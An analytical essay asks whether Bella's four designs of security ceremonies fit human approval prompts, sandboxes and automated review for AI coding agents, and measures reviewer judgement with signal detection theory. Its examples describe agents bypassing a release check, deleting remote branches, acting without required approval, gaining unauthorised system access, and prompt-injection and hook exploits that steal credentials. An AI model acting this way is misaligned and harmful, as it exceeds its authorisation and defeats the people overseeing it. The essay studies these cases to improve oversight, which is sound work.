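# Do the four designs of security ceremonies carry over to human approval of AI agents?

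## Security ceremonies and approval prompts for AI agents

A security ceremony is a security protocol together with the people who take part in it and the steps they perform. The protocol itself covers only the messages that computers exchange, such as those a browser and a bank's server send to set up an encrypted connection. The ceremony also includes the customer, who has to go to the right site, type a password and log out afterwards. Researchers have used the concept to analyse password setup, phone unlocking and aircraft boarding.

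An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out work on a computer by itself. Many agents stop before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or deny that one action. Responding to these prompts is a newer security task than logging in to a website, but in both cases the system's safety depends partly on what a person does in front of a screen.

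### People as nodes in a protocol

Carl Ellison, a computer security researcher, set out the idea of a ceremony in 2007. The abstract of his paper, reprinted in the Shostack + Friends blog post *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), describes a ceremony as a network protocol extended to include people as nodes alongside computers. The links between nodes then include user interfaces, conversations between people, and physical objects that carry data. Protocol designers call a step, such as a phone call to read out a code, "out-of-band" when the protocol needs it but leaves it to someone else. In a ceremony these steps are in-band, so the designer has to analyse them too. The definition covers every application with a user interface.

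Martimiano and Martina, in *Six Characters in Search of a Security Problem*, quote Ellison's description of the human node. Like a computer node, it has a state and receives and sends messages, but no engineer writes its rules, so the designer has to discover them "by observing actual human behaviour". Ellison also holds a secure ceremony to a higher standard than a secure protocol, because it has to withstand the manipulation of people as well as technical attack. In Ellison's account, some secure protocols imply ceremonies that nobody can make secure.

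The login for the web version of WhatsApp is a good small example. Bella (2020) reconstructs it in *Out to Explore the Cybersecurity Planet*, but cautions that the full details are proprietary. When a person opens the WhatsApp page on a computer, the browser sends an identifier to WhatsApp's server. The server creates a 128-character passcode, keeps a copy and sends the passcode back to the browser, which displays it as a QR code. The person scans the code with WhatsApp on a phone, and the phone app sends the passcode to the server, which compares it with the stored copy. If the two match, the app releases the person's chats to the browser.

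The person's part in this is small but has a weak point. In Bella's notation, the person recognises only *some* QR code, since nobody can read the passcode in it by eye. An attacker can open the real WhatsApp page, copy the code and put it on a fake page. A victim who scans it there gives the attacker's browser access to the victim's chats. Every computer has followed the protocol correctly, so an analysis that covers only the computers will miss this failure in the ceremony.

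Giampaolo Bella, a computer scientist at the University of Catania, starts from three kinds of human failure. First, people make errors. They fail to do what they meant to do, such as logging out of a shared computer, or a momentary lapse makes them do something they never intended. Second, people get round security on purpose, often because it is a burden. Bella mentions premises that require a card and a PIN, where people leave their cards in a public rack outside the entrance, near the PIN pad. Third, people are deceived (social engineering) into serving somebody else's malicious aims, like the victim of the fake WhatsApp page. The distinction matters for design because clearer wording may help somebody who is confused, but it probably does little for somebody who understands the rule and finds it a nuisance.

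### From a tool call to a decision

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an AI agent as a model that directs its own processes and use of tools. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) use the term for the whole system, in which a language model works with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. Anthropic's list of an agent's parts is close to this wider definition: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can reach. The wider definition is more useful for questions of approval, because the parts around the model issue the approval prompts.

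A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. The surrounding application reads the request, performs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request. An approval prompt appears between the request and the operation.

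Take Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, which runs on the developer's own machine. A developer asks it to repair a bug and make sure that the tests still pass. The model edits a file and then emits a call to the command-line tool with the argument `npm test`, which in a JavaScript project starts the tests. Nothing has run yet. Anthropic's documentation gives the order in which the program now checks the call:

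1. Hooks, which are custom scripts that the developer or an employer has installed. A hook can refuse the call outright.
2. Deny rules. A match blocks the call, even if a hook has approved it.
3. Ask rules. A match sends the call to a person for confirmation, even where an allow rule also matches.
4. The permission mode, a general setting for the session. Some modes approve whole classes of action at this point.
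5. Allow rules. A match normally lets the call run without a prompt.
6. The person, who receives the calls that no earlier step has settled. (Developers who build their own software on the same system can supply a function that answers instead.)

The program, not the model, enforces these rules. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, written instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. An approval prompt therefore appears because a rule or a default requires it, whereas whether an agent asks its user about an unclear task depends on how the model behaves.

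In Manual mode, if no rule covers `npm test`, the developer has to decide whether it runs. The screen shows a heading ("Bash command", after a common command-line program), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a line saying that it requires approval. The developer can choose from four answers. "Yes" runs the command once. A second option also saves a rule allowing commands that begin with `npm test`, and the rule applies in future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. A third approves the command and switches the session to a mode in which a second model does the reviewing. "No" stops the agent's turn unless the developer attaches a reason, in which case the model receives the reason and continues. The developer can also add a comment to "Yes", but the model receives it only after the command has run, so the comment can't set a condition on running it.

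If the developer approves, Claude Code runs the tests and returns the output to the model, and the loop starts again. The loop may repeat dozens of times in a single task.

The developer should usually approve `npm test`. But the command runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under that name, and the agent may have just edited that file, so the same two words on the screen could have quite different consequences. The right answer to an approval prompt therefore depends on the case, unlike on the genuine WhatsApp page, where scanning the code is always right.

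The timing of the request also matters. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes vulnerabilities that outsiders reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, three of which exploited code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded somebody else's repository that contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder, so the attacker's hook ran first. Each piece worked as written but the steps were in the wrong order, so Anthropic changed Claude Code to read such files only after the developer had answered.

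### Other ways to oversee an agent

By default, Claude Code no longer starts in a mode that prompts a person to approve each action. According to Anthropic, from version 2.1.283, sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor normally begin in auto mode, a form of automated review in which a model, instead of a person, decides whether an agent's action may run. OpenAI offers something similar for its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary around the main agent's workspace.

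In plan review, the person reads, edits and approves a whole plan before the agent starts work. A standing rule is set in advance and allows a whole class of actions, blocks it or refers it to the user; the deny, ask and allow rules above are standing rules. With interruption, the person lets the agent work and stops it when it goes off track. Review afterwards relies on records of what the agent did, and OpenAI (2026) counts telemetry that explains an agent's behaviour among the things security teams need.

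A sandbox is a technical boundary around the files and network connections that an agent's commands can reach, and it involves no decisions about single actions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what Codex can do, from the approval policy, which determines when it has to stop and ask. On a developer's machine, the operating system enforces the boundary. By default, Codex can write only in the current workspace and has no network access, and it asks for approval when a command needs to go further. Anthropic also distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it can do. Limits are useful because they hold whatever the cause of the trouble, since credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak out of it.

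### Why an agent may attempt something harmful

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The most ordinary is overeagerness: the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), possibly meaning only those on their own machine, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. In another, a check stopped a software release, and the agent retried with an option that skipped the check. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

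An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a wrong belief about the facts, such as that a shared resource is a test copy. Honest mistakes and overeagerness are not always clearly distinct. In one case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

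In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in a file, web page or email that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. The attack works because language models, as Michael and Roesner put it, unavoidably conflate instructions and data. For example, an agent searching an inbox may find a message telling it to forward the last ten emails to a stranger, and a vulnerable model might comply. The attack can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt's routine setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Here the attacker gets control of the agent by deceiving a person, which is Bella's third failure.

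The remaining cause is misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see this in practice at the time. It has since published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems.

All four can produce the same line of text on the screen. To catch an overeager command, the person has to compare it with the original request. To catch a mistake, the person has to know the fact that the agent got wrong, and for an injection it helps to know what the agent has been reading. (A user who wants the harm is a separate problem, and a prompt is little help there, because the same user answers it.)

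### What carries over

An approval prompt is part of a ceremony by Ellison's definition, but the lessons of older ceremonies may not apply to it. Ellison divided a ceremony's nodes into computers, which engineers program, and people, whom engineers have to observe. A language model fits this division poorly because it is a computer whose behaviour engineers also have to learn partly by observing it.

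Bella sorts security ceremonies into four designs: some leave people free to act as they like, some force them to comply, some attract them into complying, and some hide the security step. Do these designs also describe how people approve and monitor AI agents? Do people fail at this task in the same ways they fail at logins and warnings? Do the remedies researchers recommend for logins and warnings still help when a person has to judge an agent's next command? These questions may well have different answers.

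## The four designs and how to tell them apart

Bella's 2020 article in the *Journal of Intellectual Capital* presents its typology as a story about space exploration. Human ancestors brought security ceremonies to Earth from a distant planet called Cybersecurity, and Bella, looking through a telescope, has found four cities there. The cities stand for the four designs:

- A free-choice design (Democratic City) lets people act as they like, errors and shortcuts included.
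- A compliance-forcing design (Dictatorial City) leaves the person no way to proceed except the prescribed one.
- People follow a beautiful design (Beautiful City) because they find it rewarding.
- In an invisible design (Invisible City), the person does not perceive the security step.

Bella uses "democratic" and "dictatorial" without political meaning. Each label describes only the security measure inside a ceremony, such as the login, rather than the whole product.

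### What each design does to a person's choice

In a free-choice design, the designers expect people to behave in a certain way, but nothing forces them to. Bella gives the example of file-sharing links in the online storage services Dropbox and Box. A user could create a long link to a file and send it to friends, and anybody who had the link could open the file without a password. News reports in 2014 described two ways these links leaked. Some users put the link in a search bar instead of the address bar, which passed it to the search engine. And if a shared document contained a link to another website, clicking on it sent that website the document's address. In both cases, the software worked as its designers intended. Bella thinks that free-choice designs deal with people incorrectly, because much of the responsibility for a failure falls on users whose behaviour the designers did not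 account for.

A ceremony can impose a rule and still belong in this class. Many organisations make people change their passwords periodically, but people often just alter the old password in a simple, predictable way, so attackers only have to adjust their guessing. The rule determines when people change their passwords, but security still depends on how good a password they choose.

In a compliance-forcing design, people can decide little beyond whether to start the ceremony. The system then fixes how they take each step and what information, object or device they use. Bella compares this with poka-yoke, a manufacturing practice of designing parts and tools so that workers can hardly use them wrongly. People in Dictatorial City are as fallible and as malicious as anywhere else, but their behaviour can't undermine the security measure. At most, they have to remember a short secret or carry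 something like an identity card. They never have to answer an open question, such as whether to trust a server that the system can't identify.

In a beautiful design, people comply because they want to. Bella describes them as fulfilled by the interaction, whereas people in Dictatorial City are "somewhat enslaved". In an invisible design, the security step happens while people pursue their own goal, so they never face a decision about it.

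Whether a design forces compliance depends on the options the system offers, which an engineer can largely find out by inspecting it. Beauty depends on how people feel about a step and invisibility on whether they notice it, so testing for either requires asking people or watching them. Because these three properties depend on different kinds of fact, a single ceremony can have two of them, or all three. Free choice differs from them because Bella defines it mainly as a design in which the designers have done nothing about the human factor.

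### Passwords, WhatsApp and the iPhone

Bella applies the definitions to several everyday ceremonies, four of which are ways to set a password. In the first, the person can choose anything, including "123456", which still turned up among 5 million passwords leaked in 2018. The second follows guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2004. The person still invents the password, but the system requires it to be long enough and to mix letters, numbers and special characters. In the third, which Bella derives from NIST's 2017 guidance, the computer picks the secret at random. Because the computer also limits wrong guesses, the secret can be as short as six digits. In the fourth, which is Bella's own idea and was inspired by earlier research, the person plays a game that always produces a strong password.

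The first three leave the person less and less choice, and Bella ranks them in that order.

For WhatsApp, Bella compares the real web login by QR code with an imaginary one in which the person types the 128-character passcode into the phone by hand. This is the cleanest comparison in the article because only the method of entry changes. Both versions leave the person equally little choice, so Bella rates both as compliance-forcing. Typing the passcode would be tedious, so only the scan counts as beautiful.

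The owner of an iPhone 5 pressed a button to wake the screen and then entered a PIN. In the iPhone 5S, Apple built a fingerprint reader into the button, so the same press also proved who the owner was. Bella rates the 5S ceremony as invisible. He rates neither phone's ceremony as compliance-forcing, because the owner could switch the login off and wake the phone without any check.

The table gives Bella's ratings for all eight ceremonies. A question mark shows that he regards the rating as a subjective one.

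| Ceremony | Compliance-forcing | Beautiful | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, no constraints | No | Yes? | No |
| Password, NIST 2004 | Partly | No? | No |
| Password, NIST 2017 | Yes | Yes? | No |
| Password from a game | Yes | Yes | No |
| WhatsApp web login, scanned code | Yes | Yes | No |
| WhatsApp web login, typed passcode | Yes | No | No |
| iPhone 5 wake-up | No | No? | No |
| iPhone 5S wake-up | No | Yes? | Yes |

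In the top row, Bella tentatively calls the unconstrained password beautiful because it gives people a sense of freedom. But this ceremony fits the definition of free choice, and Bella writes elsewhere in the article that free-choice ceremonies cannot exist in the other three cities. A beautiful design is also one that people follow as its designers prescribed, and the designers of this ceremony prescribed almost nothing. "Beautiful" seems to mean only "pleasant" in this row. The stricter meaning is more useful, because a pleasant screen improves security only if it leads people to carry out the security step.

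The NIST 2017 row depends on how Bella reads the guidance. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Grassi, Newton and colleagues, 2017) offers two options. A password needs at least eight characters if the user chooses it, and at least six if the service provider chooses it at random. Bella's 2020 article uses the second option, which takes the choice away from the user. *An Investigation into the "Beautification" of Security Ceremonies*, published a year earlier by Bella, Renaud and colleagues, uses the first. In that version, people choose whatever password they want, and the system only limits wrong attempts. (100 online respondents barely preferred it to the 2004 rules, by 51 to 49.) So the same guidance can produce either a ceremony that forces compliance or one that mostly leaves people free. NIST (2025) has since replaced the 2017 document but keeps both options.

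The iPhone ratings also depend on a setting. *The Cybersecurity Planet* (Bella, 2022), a set of seminar slides, lists phone login as an example of the compliance-forcing design because people can no longer disable it. If a manufacturer removes the option to turn login off, the ceremony changes class even though the person presses the same button as before. A rating therefore has to refer to a particular configuration of a product, and it can go out of date.

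### Combined designs, separate roles and no scale

A ceremony can combine more than one design, as the table shows. The WhatsApp scan is both compliance-forcing and beautiful, and the iPhone 5S wake-up is invisible and perhaps beautiful too.

Bella also rates a ceremony separately for each person in it. When passengers board a plane, for example, the traditional procedure forces compliance on the passenger but leaves the gate attendant free to skip a check. Similarly, an employer may be free to choose whether to install a hook in a programming agent, while the developer using the agent can't override the hook when it blocks a command. Calling that arrangement "compliance-forcing" without saying for whom would hide the employer's choice.

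Finally, the features have no scale. Bella marks each one with a tick, a cross or a tilde for "to some extent", and doesn't define its range. He ranks some ceremonies, such as those with passwords, by how much they force people, but he can't say by how much they differ, or whether the WhatsApp scan could become more beautiful than it is. He defines an end point only for invisibility, which is complete when machines have taken over a person's whole role. He then has to leave open whether a ceremony can force somebody who no longer takes part, which he calls a philosophical question.

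### How the typology developed

The idea began with beauty alone, in *Security is Beautiful* (Bella and Viganò, 2015), a position paper for a workshop on security protocols. Bella and Viganò observed that people get round security when they find it a burden, and proposed making it part of an experience that people enjoy, subject to three requirements. They took inspiration from fiction, including an episode of the children's cartoon *Peppa Pig* in which Peppa hears of a secret club with a password and immediately wants to join.

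At that stage, Bella and Viganò saw forcing as an error that beauty would correct. They wrote that specialists who still wanted to force users onto specific paths were "fundamentally wrong". They predicted that people who repeatedly have to do things that don't fit their normal way of working will use the system less or try to subvert it. Five years later, Bella listed forcing as one of three ways to make a ceremony secure, though the 2022 slides still warn that people under such a design may feel oppressed and "ultimately blow up".

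At the 2015 workshop, Virgil Gligor cited the computer scientist Butler Lampson in saying that security has always been inconvenient, and asked how anybody could make it beautiful. Bruce Christianson answered with the example of a pub chain that began requiring bar staff to sign in to the till with a physical token each time they used it. Managers expected the staff to tape their tokens to the tills, but the staff liked the system very much because signing in at any till brought up the order they had been working on. Christianson added that if they had seen it as only a security feature, they would have looked for a way round it.

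A year later, *Invisible Security (Transcript of Discussion)*, Bella's talk at the same workshop, set out four ways to make security invisible. Designers can attach a security step to something people already do, as on the iPhone 5S, or to a new function that people will want. They can also merge two security steps, as when one password both decrypts a laptop's disk and logs the user in, or simplify a single step internally.

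Bella's example of the second way was Christianson's till, this time in a restaurant. The waiters swipe a card and enter a PIN at every till, so they can hardly fail to notice the security step. It stopped annoying them because they got something useful in return. By the 2020 definitions, that makes the till a beautiful design, not an invisible one. The two are easy to confuse because people stop complaining in both cases, but with a beautiful design the person still knows that a security step is taking place.

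Bella limited the idea to everyday uses. In the talk he objected to stacking defences for people doing ordinary things like checking a bank account on the underground, but accepted that it makes sense for highly sensitive systems, such as military ones. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who took notes at the workshop, was not sure about the principle. In his *Security Protocols 2016* (2016), he ends his summary of the talk by asking whether making security invisible will make it stronger.

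The planet first appears in *Cybersecurity's Way Forward* (Bella, 2016), a position paper from September of that year. The paper describes only three cities. Security often fails in Old City, and the road out of it forks to Beautiful City and Invisible City. WhatsApp and the iPhone 5S are already the main examples. The 2020 article replaced Old City with Democratic City and added Dictatorial City.

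### Does human behaviour stop mattering?

Bella's main claim is that forcing, beauty and invisibility each strengthen a free-choice ceremony, and that the result "will be effective no matter the interaction with humans". Much of this is true by definition. If people in Beautiful City love to follow every ceremony precisely, their behaviour can't break a ceremony, and Bella calls this a logical consequence of his assumption. In practice, somebody has to show that a real ceremony fits the definition, and several of Bella's examples don't quite fit it.

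According to the table, the WhatsApp login has two of the three protective properties. A fake page can still trick people, because the system controls how they scan the code but lets them decide where. Passwords have a similar weakness. A computer-chosen password can't be "123456", but its owner can type it into a fraudulent website, and NIST says in its current guidance that passwords are not phishing-resistant. Bella concedes that no existing measure fully prevents people from deliberately sharing their secrets. The iPhone 5S login also didn't protect people who had switched it off.

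The claim is easier to defend for a single step than for a whole ceremony. Having a computer pick the password removes the human error of picking a bad one. It does much less to prevent deception or to stop people from getting round security on purpose, which are two of the three failures Bella began with.

Bella's incident data support the diagnosis that designers should take human behaviour into account, but they don't show that any of the three remedies works. In a 2014 report, IBM found that human error contributed to over 95 percent of the incidents it investigated. Verizon's 2019 report on data breaches counted errors as a cause in 21 percent of them and found social attacks, which work by deceiving people, in 33 percent. The 2020 article reports no trial in which people made fewer mistakes with a beautiful or invisible ceremony than with an ordinary one.

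The evidence is mostly Bella's own judgement rather than trials. In 2016 he wrote that he gathered "from random discussions" that scanning QR codes normally thrills people. By 2020 he was citing the wide use of WhatsApp's web version, but people may put up with the scan because they want a proper keyboard. The case for forcing is somewhat better, since one can see from a system's design that a certain mistake is impossible. The claims about beauty and invisibility are conjectures about how people will react, and Bella generally labels them as such.

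Bella has other reservations. Software bugs remain even if people cause no failures. Somebody also has to administer a compliance-forcing system, and Bella does not know how Dictatorial City manages this. He supposes that the systems maintain themselves or that the administrators always act correctly. That is a large assumption, because a careless administrator could set bad rules for everyone else. Removing people from a check may also have drawbacks that nobody has fully explored, since a person can notice suspicious behaviour that a machine would miss unless programmed to look for it. Bella suspects that the best design depends on the application, but he offers no method for choosing one.

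The 2022 slides are even more cautious. They list a drawback for each remedy: forcing may frustrate people, beauty is subjective, and invisibility may leave people less aware of security. Bella also writes of each one that he is "yet unsure this is at all possible in general".

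## What it would mean for the typology to transfer

Bella built his typology from passwords, phone logins and boarding gates. Somebody who thinks that it also applies to AI agents could mean three different things:

- The categories fit. Each procedure for approving or monitoring an agent belongs to one or more of the four designs.
- People fail in the same ways. When they oversee agents, they make errors, get round the check on purpose or fall for deception, much as they do at a login screen.
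- The remedies work. Oversight becomes safer if designers force people to carry it out, make it attractive or hide it.

These claims are largely independent. The categories might fit even if none of the remedies helped. People might also approve an agent's requests as carelessly as they click through browser warnings and still need a different remedy, because paying attention is enough to remember to log out of a shared computer but may not be enough to judge a command. The claims also need different evidence. Inspecting products can show whether the categories fit, but finding out how people fail requires watching them, and testing a remedy requires comparing results with and without it.

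No published work seems to apply Bella's four designs to agents. The closest is *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), which builds on Ellison's ceremonies to examine how a service can be sure that a person, not the agent, approved an action. It does not cover whether people rubber-stamp the requests. The comparison therefore combines research on security ceremonies with research on agent permissions, two fields that have mostly developed separately.

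### Sorting nine ways to oversee an agent

Bella rates the passenger and the gate attendant separately, and an agent likewise needs its own rating, because one procedure can treat the agent and its user very differently. For example, *Sema Code* (2026) describes an engine for programming agents in which a request for approval suspends the agent until the user answers or aborts the work. This design forces compliance for the agent but is free-choice for the user, who can give any answer without having read the request.

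The table sorts nine procedures on this basis. In a typed confirmation, the person has to type something before the action runs, such as the name of the database the agent is about to delete. A bypass mode switches approval prompts off. Michael and Roesner point out that Claude Code's version doesn't have a model review the actions in the person's place.

| Procedure | For the user | For the agent |
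|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Free choice (has to answer, but can give any answer) | Compliance-forcing |
| Typed confirmation | Compliance-forcing for the typing, free choice for the decision | Compliance-forcing |
| Standing rule | Free choice when writing it, invisible when it allows or blocks an action | Compliance-forcing under deny and ask rules, free choice under allow rules |
| Bypass mode | Free choice when switching it on, then no step | Free choice |
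| Plan review | Free choice | Compliance-forcing until the user approves, then depends on whether the program enforces the plan |
| Automated review | Mostly invisible | Compliance-forcing |
| Sandbox | No step | Compliance-forcing |
| Interruption | Free choice, at no set moment | Free choice until the user stops it |
| Later review | Free choice | No step (the action has already run) |

No entry is labelled "beautiful", because a product's documentation can't show how people feel about a step. Only forcing and free choice have a clear meaning when applied to the agent. A language model probably could not find a check rewarding in Bella's sense.

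Seven of the nine entries for the user include free choice. That is accurate but not very informative, because it groups a prompt before a single command with reading a log the next morning. The typology doesn't include timing, although it matters a great deal whether a person sees a mistake before or after the damage.

Automated review fits the typology better than one might expect. In Bella's description of traditional plane boarding, the gate attendant makes two validity checks and four comparisons for each passenger. In one of his later versions, the gate reads an electronic identity document and compares the passenger's fingerprint or face with the data stored on it. This leaves the attendant with nothing to do, so Bella marks the role with the empty-set symbol. Automated review similarly leaves the user with nothing to do, at least for requests that the reviewing model settles by itself.

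The sandbox is harder to place because it constrains the agent, while all four designs are ways of dealing with human behaviour. Calling it invisible to the user stretches the term. The owner of an iPhone 5S performs the security step by pressing the button, perhaps without noticing, whereas the user of a sandboxed agent performs no step until the agent asks to go outside the boundary. Somebody did choose where the boundary runs, and may have chosen freely, but that happened earlier and the person may have been someone other than the user.

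Interruption causes a deeper problem, because formal work on ceremonies starts from a set of prescribed actions. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025), for example, calls a human action "normal" if the ceremony prescribes it and treats mistakes as departures from the prescribed actions. Somebody watching an agent has no such list, and no rule requires them to stop it at the twelfth command rather than the thirteenth. If they never stop it, they may have neglected their job or had no reason to act, and only the agent's behaviour can show which.

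*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates monitoring (noticing signs of a problem) from intervention (stopping, overriding or modifying what the system does). A designer can specify an intervention exactly, down to which key to press. Monitoring has no such fixed form, so a ceremony description can include a stop button but can't specify when to use it.

### What researchers propose and what companies ship

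Two surveys from 2026 give an idea of how common these procedures are. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals and compared them with five commercial agents. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian counted the security mechanisms in 21 products.

As of April 2026, 16 of those products let people set the agent's scope, such as the folders it may access. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was working, and 14 let people write policies. Wang and colleagues also looked for two mechanisms proposed by researchers, but found neither in any of the products. Eight papers had proposed labelling data as trusted or untrusted, and five had proposed using a model to check each action against the user's original request.

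Michael and Roesner found a similar gap. Only 3 of the 21 proposals rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, while 4 of the 5 commercial agents do (Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and the ordinary chat mode of ChatGPT). Five proposals predict suitable permissions from the user's request and the context instead of asking the user for rules. Twelve enforce permissions without leaving the decision to a model. In Bella's terms, researchers mostly propose designs that force the agent and are nearly invisible to the user while it runs, whereas companies mostly give the user a free choice at each prompt. The proposals are weaker at letting users change or revoke a permission later. Only six clearly allow it, two of them only between sessions.

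The counts are already becoming outdated. Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that both Claude and Codex used models to review actions. This is similar to checking actions against the user's request, which Wang and colleagues had not found in any product in April. Claude Code now normally starts in auto mode, so the share of oversight that users never see has probably grown since both surveys.

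Michael and Roesner also found a case that shows how easy it is to put a product in the wrong row of the table. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log recorded that the action required no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. A user who read the menu would have put the setting in the first row, but some of the checks belonged under automated review. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, while its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permissions to set and opened Gmail without asking.

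On this evidence, the categories fit reasonably well as descriptions if each rating specifies a role, configuration and moment. The typology needs another category for people who have no step to perform, and it does little to distinguish among the many procedures that leave the user free.

### The argument for carrying over the remedies

Bella's articles are about older ceremonies, so the case for using his remedies on agents needs spelling out. It would run roughly as follows:

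1. Approving an agent's action is a human step in a security ceremony.
2. Apart from technical bugs, a ceremony fails only when people depart from the step that its designers prescribed.
3. Forcing, beauty and invisibility each make people carry out the prescribed step, or remove the need for them to do so.
4. Therefore, each of these remedies would make the approval of agents secure, apart from technical bugs.

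The first premise is true by Ellison's definition of a ceremony. The remedies may not work as intended in real products, as the fake WhatsApp page shows, but we can assume for the sake of argument that they do. The weak premise is that failures come only from departures from the prescribed steps, so that a ceremony is secure if everyone follows them.

Whether this is true depends on the kind of step. In a scripted step, such as scanning the code on the genuine WhatsApp page, the designers fix the correct action in advance, so a person who performs it has done everything the ceremony needs from them. In a judgement step, such as approving or refusing a command, the correct action depends on the case. The designers can require a developer to answer the request to run `npm test`, but they cannot prescribe the answer.

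Imagine a reviewer who opens every request, reads it to the end and then always approves it. This person complies fully. They never skip a request or get round the prompt, and an auditor would find a complete record of careful reading. But every harmful action goes ahead exactly as it would without a reviewer, only a little later. (The organisation does at least gain a name to put next to each decision.)

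A defender of the argument could reply that the real instruction is to approve a request only if it is safe and the user has authorised it, so this reviewer has not done the prescribed step. Security then follows from compliance, more or less by definition, but the problem moves to the premise about the remedies. A system can force a person to wait, scroll or type because it can detect whether they have done so. To force the right answer, it would need to have that answer already, and then the person's approval would be unnecessary. Beauty has a similar limit, since somebody who enjoys reviewing may still not know that a command deletes a resource that colleagues are using. An invisible check takes the decision away from the person, so safety depends on the accuracy of the rule or model that replaces them.

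The argument therefore works only if "the prescribed step" means giving *an* answer in one premise and giving the *right* answer in the other. The remedies can still help with agents, because much of what surrounds a judgement step is scripted. The request has to reach the person before the action runs, and the program has to run exactly the command the person approved. Forcing can secure both. Anthropic made this kind of repair when it changed the point at which Claude Code reads a repository's settings.

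### Measuring how well a reviewer judges

Since a reviewer can comply perfectly and protect nothing, measuring compliance isn't enough. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, offers a better measure. It describes how well an observer separates two kinds of case, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats the monitoring of AI systems as a task of this kind. For somebody reviewing an agent's requests, two rates matter:

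- The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful or unauthorised requests that the reviewer denies. The unsafe approval rate is 1 − H.
- The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of legitimate requests that the reviewer denies.

The theory supposes that each request arouses some degree of suspicion and that the reviewer denies it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread within each group. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses to study when language models act, are:

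d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones at all. The value of c is positive if the reviewer tends to approve requests and negative if the reviewer tends to deny them.

Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 harmful and 100 legitimate requests. A calm reviewer denies 80 of the harmful requests and 20 of the legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a c of 0. A suspicious reviewer denies 95 of the harmful requests and 60 of the legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39 and a c of about −0.95. The suspicious reviewer is worse at telling the requests apart, but has a lower unsafe approval rate (5 percent against 20) because they deny more requests of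 both kinds. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about people who check AI-assisted work, where a test that counts only hits gives suspicious people higher scores.

The reviewer who always approves has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0, and z(0) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count of denials and one to each total, so both rates become 0.5/101. Their difference on the z scale is 0, so d′ is 0, and c is about 2.58. Somebody who denies everything also has a d′ of 0, with a c of about −2.58. That person does block every harmful action, but the agent can't do any work. (The correction is only this tidy when the groups are equally large. With 10 harmful and 90 legitimate requests, it would credit the reviewer who always approves with a d′ of about 0.85.)

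*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports measured approval rates from an experiment that divided 80 volunteers among four approval interfaces. Each volunteer decided on six harmful and six benign requests, in tasks involving email, shared documents and purchasing. The first and simplest interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log but organised them around what the action would bring about, since the danger sometimes lay in earlier steps. The values of d′ and c in the table are calculated from the approval rates using the formulas above.

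| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

All 80 people answered all 12 of their requests, so compliance in the narrow sense was 100 percent with every interface. The unsafe approval rate still ranged from 24 to 55 percent.

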